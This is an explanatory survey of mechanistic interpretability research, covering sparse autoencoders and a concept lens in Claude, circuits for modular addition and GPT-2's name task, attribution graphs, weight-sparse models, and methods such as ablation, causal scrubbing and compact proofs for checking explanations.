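| Model names an item it was told to think of (new item reaches its top five answers) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step question (intended new answer comes first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

In the first test, the lens part held only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variation but had most of the effect. In the second, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers stopped it from changing the relevant lens directions further on.

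Much of what the model does does not depend on these directions. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed its answer about which language it was reading, and changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Hugo, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. Typically about 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The SAE features that lie outside them mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

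Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens finds only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in material that an AI reads, appears as two separate words. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, and it reveals almost nothing in the first third of the layers. The researchers also can't make sense of some of the lists. They don't claim that the lens would reveal every sophisticated plan, because a well-practised habit might run without these directions. Because the lens starts from words, everything it finds has a name, so it cannot show how much of the network has none.

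Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks are valuable. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes several that the company invited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes that the evidence for some kind of working memory persuaded him, and that his group reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, Alibaba's open model. But swapping the model's choice of item had a weak effect, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is less capable.

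On two-step questions, Nanda's group found that swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. A model might therefore be doing something simpler, such as adding a general direction for "Frenchness" to "capital city" to get Paris, without working out France as a separate step. Gurnee and colleagues had evidence against this in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda suspects his own questions were too easy.

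His group also found that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" when Qwen processed puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, such as this one. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these tokens, the model missed the joke more often. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that other models may have similar parts that the lens cannot show because their vocabularies have no single token for them.

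Nanda rates the lens as about as useful as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and easier to make. He expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, but also more unimportant ones and more noise. He would use the lens to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, not to confirm them, and he expects many false alarms.

### Dividing the weights instead

SAEs, probes and the lens all divide up activations, which depend on the text as well as on the network, so they could pick out a pattern that is common in the text but the network never uses. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weights, the part of the network that does the computing. Researchers then at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, introduced it in early 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published an improved version that year.

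They look for a set of components that add up to the original weights:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_n$$

Each component should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. For example, a layer might double its first number and reverse the sign of its second. One component could do the doubling and another the reversing. On the input (3, 0), removing the second component leaves the output at (6, 0), because reversing the sign of 0 changes nothing. During training, the improved method estimates which components an input doesn't need, weakens them by random amounts, and penalises any change in the output.

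The approach has an advantage over SAEs because its components must add up to the whole network, so the division leaves nothing out. Each component is also an operation the network performs, such as doubling a number, rather than just something it contains. But the 2025 tests used small networks, mostly ones whose correct parts the researchers already knew, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. People would also still have to name the components, and an exact division of the weights could produce millions of pieces, each doing something that no human word describes.

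### The tool or the parts?

Most of the failures are stronger evidence against SAEs than against nameable parts. Absorption follows from the penalty on strengths, so a method without that penalty might not suffer from it. The DeepMind result gives some support to the linear representation hypothesis, because the probe that beat the SAE was a single direction with a human name. Probes alone are weak evidence, though. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that finding information in a layer doesn't explain how the model uses it. The swaps in Claude are stronger evidence, because changing a named part changed the conclusions that depended on it.

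Other findings are harder to attribute to the tool. Networks can represent the days of the week as a circle, which shows that some parts aren't single directions. Splitting may mean that concepts have no natural size, in which case every dictionary would partly reflect its maker's choices. The unexplained remainder could be noise, features that a better method would find, or computation that doesn't divide into concepts at all. We can't tell which from its size alone, because the lens directions were also a small share of the activations and mattered a great deal.

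How bad this is depends on what people wanted from the parts. Marks says many researchers valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", in which people would list everything a model represents and check the list for danger. That plan requires a complete and accurate list, which no method has produced for a large model. Marks thinks people who were counting on the plan should lower their hopes considerably. He wasn't counting on it himself, because he believes that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

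## Do the parts add up to an explanation?

Knowing what some of a network's parts represent doesn't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of the parts and connections that together carry out one task. They have come closest to a complete account with the small network mentioned above, which learned to add numbers on a clock face.

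### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. They keep a separate list of activations for each word or symbol in the input. Attention heads copy information from one position in the input to another, and layers of neurons, called MLPs, process each position separately. This network had one layer, with 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 230,000 weights.

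The team trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

By then the network was representing numbers as angles. The method is easy to follow by hand with 7 in place of 113. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. On a circle with the numbers 0 to 6 spaced evenly, 51.4 degrees apart, 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Adding the two angles gives 411.4 degrees, which is one full circle plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. This works because a full circle corresponds to 7, so the angle left over after a full circle gives the remainder.

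The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 3, the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434. For 5, they are −0.223 and −0.975. The identities give 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees.

The network must then turn this angle back into a number. It gives every candidate answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins:

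$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, each *k* is how many times the numbers wind around the circle, and each *α* is a constant. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every term peaks when *c* is the right answer. In the example with 7, two windings with equal constants give these scores:

| Candidate answer | One winding | Two windings | Total |
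|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Using several windings widens the gap between the right answer's score and its neighbours' scores. If the 113 numbers were wound around the circle only once, the right answer would score 1 and its nearest neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five windings, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its nearest neighbours about −2.

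Nanda and colleagues tested this account against the whole network. The formula explained 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million output scores, one for each possible answer to each possible sum. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single winding. Replacing those neurons with the functions raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Deleting any one of the five windings from the output raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five windings lowered it by 70%, because the network's other computations had been making its predictions slightly worse.

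The account also explained the late jump. Nanda and colleagues could now measure, at any stage of training, how well the network did with only the five windings and how badly it did without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The team still had no way to predict when the jump would come.

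*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that adds using pictures of numbers. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention that add in other ways.

This is about as good as an explanation of a trained network gets, but the task was unusually easy to analyze. The researchers could check every possible input, and mathematicians had understood the structure of the problem long before any network learned it. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work.

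### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2

Researchers get much less help from ordinary language. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name (here "Mary") a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

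The team started at the output and worked backwards, using a method called path patching. They ran the model on the sentence but replaced the signal from one head, along one route, with the signal that head produced for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the route mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced the important ones, working back towards the input.

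They found 26 heads this way and sorted them into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and record where. Others use this record to steer the last stage, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers copy the name they attend to, now mostly "Mary", into the output. Some heads also push *against* the right answer. The team speculated that these limit the penalty when the model is wrong.

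They measured the circuit's performance by the gap between the two names' raw scores. The full model's average gap was 3.56. A gap of that size in a single sentence would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". When they froze every head outside the circuit at its average value, so that those heads carried no information about who was who, the average gap was still 87% of the full model's.

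The explanation was still incomplete in several ways. When the team disabled all the name movers, the circuit's score surprised them by dropping only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Someone who had studied only the heads active in the intact model would have wrongly predicted the effect of disabling the name movers.

They therefore devised a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The results were similar when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But a deliberate search found combinations for which the results differed by as much as 87% of the original gap, so the full model was using something that the circuit lacked. A simpler circuit, without the backups and the heads that oppose the right answer, had matched the intact model's performance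 about as well as this one. An explanation can therefore reproduce the model's normal behaviour and still be incomplete.

The MLPs, which contain the neurons, were an even larger omission. They hold about two-thirds of the weights in each of GPT-2's layers, but the study explained only attention heads. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task at all. The team left the MLPs' role for later work. Each of the 26 heads is also large, with 64 channels that may do different things.

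The circuit was incomplete, but it helped predict a mistake. It depends on detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues mentioned Mary a second time by adding a short sentence about her day just before the one in which John gives something away. With additions like this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The researchers conceded that people could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they themselves didn't fully understand what the model was doing with them.

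Choosing between two names is also only part of what the model does with such a sentence, since it could continue with "the" or "his" instead. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was 79.7% accurate on the paper's own set of these prompts, well below the 99.3% for ranking one name above the other. The circuit explains this ranking much better than it explains why the model writes a name at all.

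### Tracing an answer in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing computations in a much larger model, using features instead of whole heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

The researchers first built a replacement model. A sparse autoencoder doesn't show how one set of activations leads to the next, so they trained a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It reads the activations that enter a layer and uses a small number of active features to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLP neurons and keeps the original attention heads.

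In a test with a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on only half of the prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the team had left out any that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation, and hold the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position) at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features work as the original does.

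The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the strength of the first feature and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge is then worth 3. If a feature for naming a capital contributes 2 and everything else 0.5, the total is 5.5, and "Texas" supplied a little over half of it.

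The published graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has this shape. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, the graph shows Haiku inferring that Dallas is in Texas, then combining "Texas" with "say a capital" to reach "Austin". The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also describes planning in poems, where the model represents possible rhymes before it starts writing a line.

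The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to test it on the real one. In one test, they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" but replaced the activations for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and Claude answered "little" instead of "large". Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that interventions generally had the kind of effect the graphs predicted, with some deviations.

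The graphs are too big to read in full. Around a hundred features are active at each word, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers typically discard nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so people still have to trace the main paths and group similar features to produce a simple diagram like the one of Dallas, Texas and Austin.

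The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and the research notes on Knowledge Atlas include the same estimate. The published examples presumably come from that quarter.

One reason for the low figure is that the graphs show what information an attention head moved, but not why it took that information from one word rather than another. In one example, the smaller model correctly completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". The team suspected that "National" mainly affected where the heads attended, which the graph leaves out. The corrections also have no incoming edges in the graphs, so nobody can trace their causes.

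Each graph also covers only one prompt. The team tried to read the connections between features without reference to any prompt, which would have been closer to a general account of the model. This worked for adding small numbers, but elsewhere interference between features made the connections harder to interpret than the graphs.

Other researchers have checked and extended the work. Anthropic backed an open-source version of the tools, which people have used on small open models from Google and Meta. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's 2026 swaps of "spider" for "ant" also support the Dallas result, because they changed an intermediate step in Claude without using a replacement model.

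### Building a model to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI trained networks that are less tangled to begin with, instead of finding a better way to describe tangled ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

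After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. The program applies a milder rule to activations, keeping about a quarter of them.

The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that could perform it. They froze all other nodes at their average value over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

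The clearest circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The circuit in the published diagram is enough to do the task almost perfectly, and removing its nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance.

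Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two open brackets in 10 symbols average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, but two in 40 symbols average only 0.05. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation of the parts predicted a failure in a new situation, as white-box understanding requires, but only for one narrow behaviour.

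At a fixed size, making a model sparser made it easier to read but worsened its predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, because today's chips are designed for dense arithmetic and run little faster when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

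A readable model also does not necessarily explain how other models work. Training under an unusual restriction favours mechanisms that satisfy it, and a dense network may do the same task by a method that the restriction would have ruled out. Sparse and dense models make the same mistake with long lists, which suggests that they sometimes work alike, but two different methods can have the same weakness.

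The team tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers. The results show that researchers can use a bridge to find a useful place to intervene in a dense model, but not that the dense model runs the same circuit.

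Gao and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. The other is to bridge a sparse model to a leading one on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals, and give up on explaining the rest.

### From one behaviour to a whole network

The four cases differ in what the researchers were trying to explain as well as in how much they explained.

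| Case | Size of model | Behaviour explained | Share covered | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | About 230,000 weights | Everything the network was trained to do | 95% of the variation in its output scores | Extensive manual analysis |
| Indirect objects | About 124 million weights | Choosing between two names in one type of sentence | 87% of the gap between the names' scores, with the MLPs unexplained | Many specially designed experiments, with 26 heads to interpret |
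| Circuit tracing | Undisclosed (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Single answers to single prompts | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, with attention patterns unexplained | Reading and grouping hundreds of nodes per graph |
| Weight-sparse models | At most tens of millions of nonzero weights | A few simple choices in Python code | Nearly all of the simplest task, but little of the whole model | About one researcher-day per circuit |

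The percentages aren't comparable. The 95% covers every sum the network could receive, while the 87% covers sentences from 15 templates with only two possible answers. The quarter is the share of prompts on which people felt they had learned something. None of the figures for language models estimates how much of a whole model anyone understands.

The cases are also easier than a random sample would be. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has a method people can state in three steps. Gao's team chose three circuits because they looked simple, then worked through them by hand. The parts were only partly separate in one of these circuits, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The team admits that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

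Even a large collection of good circuits might not explain the whole network, because circuits share parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. Knowing how a weight helps close quotation marks may therefore be no help in understanding how it helps count brackets. The study starts from single weights instead of tasks and tests whether each can be explained on its own. In weight-sparse models, including one from OpenAI, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be, far more than in the dense models used for comparison.

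## How an explanation is checked, and what limits are proved

In 2023 and 2024, two peer-reviewed papers gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and both looked credible. Telling a true explanation from a merely plausible one requires more than checking that its outputs match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the values it predicts at each layer are also close to the model's real activations over some range of inputs.

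In a toy example, two networks, A and B, each receive three digits *a*, *b* and *c* and output their sum. Each has three activations between input and output, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃. Someone claims that both networks add *a* and *b* first, with *h*₁ holding *a* + *b*, *h*₂ holding *c*, and *h*₃ doing nothing. The claim about *h*₁ and *h*₂ is true of network A but false of network B, where *h*₁ holds only *a* and *h*₂ holds *b* + *c*. In both, *h*₃ is the amount by which *a* exceeds 100, so it is zero for every digit. The two networks always give the same answer, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs alone.

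### Switching parts off

Ablation means replacing an activation with a value that carries no information about the input. To check a claimed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still does the task. They also ablate parts of the circuit to see whether the model then fails. In the toy networks, setting *h*₃ to zero doesn't change the answer, and freezing *h*₁ produces wrong answers. The circuit made of *h*₁ and *h*₂ therefore passes in both networks, although the claim about what *h*₁ holds is false in B.

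The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose an activation is always 5 and the next layer subtracts 5. Setting the activation to zero makes the answer wrong, even though it carried no information. Researchers therefore often use the activation's average instead, but they have to choose which examples to average over. The GPT-2 study of "Mary" and "John" averaged over similar sentences, so the replaced activations still gave the circuit whatever information those sentences shared. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that his team's circuits in sparse models passed a slightly stricter test, because the team averaged over all the training data.

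Damaging a part can also give a misleading picture of what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one region of the bird's brain, its song breaks down, but birds that lose the region permanently soon sing again. Suddenly silencing the region had disrupted other regions that normally receive its signals. Networks can compensate too, as GPT-2's backup heads did, and by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between a part's causal relevance and its causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, which is mainly what ablation tests, while its role is the job it does.

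### Swapping in values from another input

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing, a way to test a hypothesis about what each part of a network does. The hypothesis has to specify what information each part carries. Researchers then replace a part's activation with its activation on a different input for which that information is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should make no difference.

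On the input 2, 3, 4, for example, *h*₁ supposedly carries only the sum of the first two digits, 5. The first two digits of 4, 1, 9 also add up to 5, so replacing *h*₁ with its value from that input should not change the output. Network A still outputs 9, but network B now outputs 11. In the full test, researchers make such swaps throughout the network at once, replace the values of the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random inputs, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

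Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, also uses swaps that *should* change the answer. Researchers write the explanation as a small algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and make the same change in both. If they swap in the sum of the first two digits from the input 4, 5, 1, the algorithm's variable rises from 5 to 9, and the algorithm outputs 9 + 4 = 13. Network A also gives 13, but Network B gives 11.

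| Test on the input 2, 3, 4 | Output if the claim is true | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Set *h*₃ to zero | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take *h*₁ from 4, 1, 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Take *h*₁ from 4, 5, 1 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

These tests are much harder to pass by luck, but they have gaps. A vague enough claim, such as "The network somehow turns the digits into the answer", always passes scrubbing because it allows no swap that could prove it wrong. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average score. And every test above used only digits. Given 103, 1 and 1, both networks output 102 instead of 105, because *h*₃ is no longer zero.

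### A chip that engineers already understood

Researchers can also test their methods on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses circuits such as adders to change the numbers in its small memory stores, called registers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its main transistors.

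Jonas and Kording treated the simulation as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour was only the game starting up.

They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and disabling any one of 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to use in a way the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

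Other methods found real patterns that explained little, and together they did not give the account of the chip that an engineering student learns. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct part in setting it. Whole regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method compressed the activity of every transistor into six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.

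AI researchers reply that white-box access lets them intervene far more freely than neuroscientists can. AI researchers can also choose the inputs. Jonas and Kording thought their own experiments would have meant far more if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running. A researcher could, for instance, follow the logic of causal abstraction by running a program that only adds 2 and 3, replacing the stored 2 with a 4 from another run, and checking whether the result changes from 5 to 7.

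The reply is right about the methods but less convincing about access, because researchers could run any experiment on the simulated chip too. Jonas and Kording deliberately used only the usual methods of neuroscience, so their result counts against those methods, not against understanding a system from inside. They also said that better theories would have helped, since they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Engineers know what processors contain, but nobody has a comparable list of things to search for in most of what a language model does. A researcher who finds a "deception neuron" by switching neurons off may be making the same mistake as someone who calls a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because the game fails without it.

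### Turning an explanation into a proof

An accurate explanation should make it easier to prove things about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its accuracy. Nobody could do that for a language model, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs.

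They first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. On the input 11, 11, 11, 12, the 12 therefore gets 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the gaps were bigger, the 12 would get nearly all of the attention.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation on a model's weights. The argument shows that, for any model of this design, the calculation never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation assumes that the unexplained parts take the values that reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A wrong explanation can weaken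 the guarantee but can't make it false, so the strength of the guarantee also measures how good the explanation is.

| Proof | Size of the calculation | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ operations | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its attention, copying and direct paths, and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ operations | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid the exhaustive checks | 2²¹ operations | 70.2% |

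The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input and gives up less than 5 percentage points. Across 102 ways of building proofs, the team found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism and that more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. This is good evidence that the explanation describes something real in these models.

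The difficulty comes from small parts of the model with no known pattern. Suppose 20 such parts each push a score up or down by 0.1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.45. A proof has to allow for all 20 pushing the same way, for a total of 2. If the right answer otherwise leads by 1, the model will usually be right, but the proof guarantees nothing. Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of worst cases a key challenge, which they met in single-layer models.

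Even the 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, and it does not identify them. The method also needs a formal definition of a right answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but which nobody has for honesty.

### Circuits that are hard to find

The proofs above start from an explanation that people already had. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, studies how much computation it takes to find a circuit in the first place. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form more than 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to try one by one. The paper proves that many natural versions of the search, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output, are at least NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists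 doubt that one exists. Several versions remain hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites this work for the claim that interpretability is computationally prohibitive on larger models. The theorems are about the worst case. They show that some networks would defeat any fast search, but not whether training produces such networks. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet firms plan good routes every day. However, a route that is 2% too long is still usable, whereas an explanation that misses 2% of a circuit might omit the part that matters for safety.

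Less demanding searches are easy. A researcher can remove a model's heads one at a time until the model fails at the task, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and includes at least one head it can't do without, but it may be far larger than necessary. In GPT-2 small, this search takes at most 144 tests, one per head.

### Several explanations that all pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough to search the possible explanations systematically. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and different interpretations that fitted the same circuit. Sun and Toneva summarise the finding as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

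Suppose a network has to report whether *a* + *b* + *c* is more than 12. It computes the total twice, once by starting with *a* + *b* and once by starting with *b* + *c*, and answers yes if either total is more than 12. Each route still does the task perfectly when the other is switched off, so one team could publish the *a* + *b* circuit and another the *b* + *c* circuit, and both would pass the ablation test. The two explanations conflict only if each team claims to have found the only mechanism, since a complete account would include both routes.

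This finding, unlike the hardness theorems, comes from trained networks. The networks were tiny, and it isn't clear what happens in larger ones. More parts allow more rival explanations, but a richer task may rule more of them out.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem with causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The test depends on a map that matches the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm fits every network if researchers may use any map, however complicated. They also made language models with random, untrained weights pass the test perfectly for the "Mary" and "John" task, which those models can't do.

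The map can itself perform the computation that a researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a layer holds only copies of three digits, *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, and the next layer adds all three in one step. A researcher can rewrite the digits as *a* + *b*, *b* and *c*, which gives 5, 3 and 4. Changing the 5 to 9 and translating back gives 6, 3 and 4. The network then outputs 13, as would an algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first and has that sum changed to 9, even though the network never computes *a* + *b* as a separate step.

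Given this result, causal abstraction is an informative test only if researchers restrict the map, for instance to single activations or directions. Any such restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information. The evidence that they store features as directions is good but incomplete.

### Stricter standards

Several proposals from 2026 would make it harder for a false or empty explanation to pass. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score an explanation by its length plus the length of the corrections it needs. For the toy networks, "adds three numbers" is short but needs the correction "subtract the amount by which *a* exceeds 100". Gauderis and colleagues would set a maximum acceptable error, then look for the shortest explanation that stays within it.

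They also require that someone could rebuild each part of the network from its description, to within the accepted error. This excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every part of every network but isn't enough to rebuild any of them. However, people still choose which inputs to measure the error on. If they choose only digits, they will again miss the toy networks' *h*₃.

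Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an explanation without requiring anyone to state it. They make variants of one model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the other model's activations resemble the original's as closely as the variants' do. They tried this with six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. They turned each into 100 different transformers. Their score was high for transformers that shared a procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method could expose a false claim that two models work alike, but it relies on researchers correctly identifying which parts don't affect the task.

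Hu and colleagues offer principles of inference instead of a score. Their principles are that researchers should treat their choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test, check how far a result depends on how they measured it, and, once they know what the parts do, find out how the parts depend on one another.

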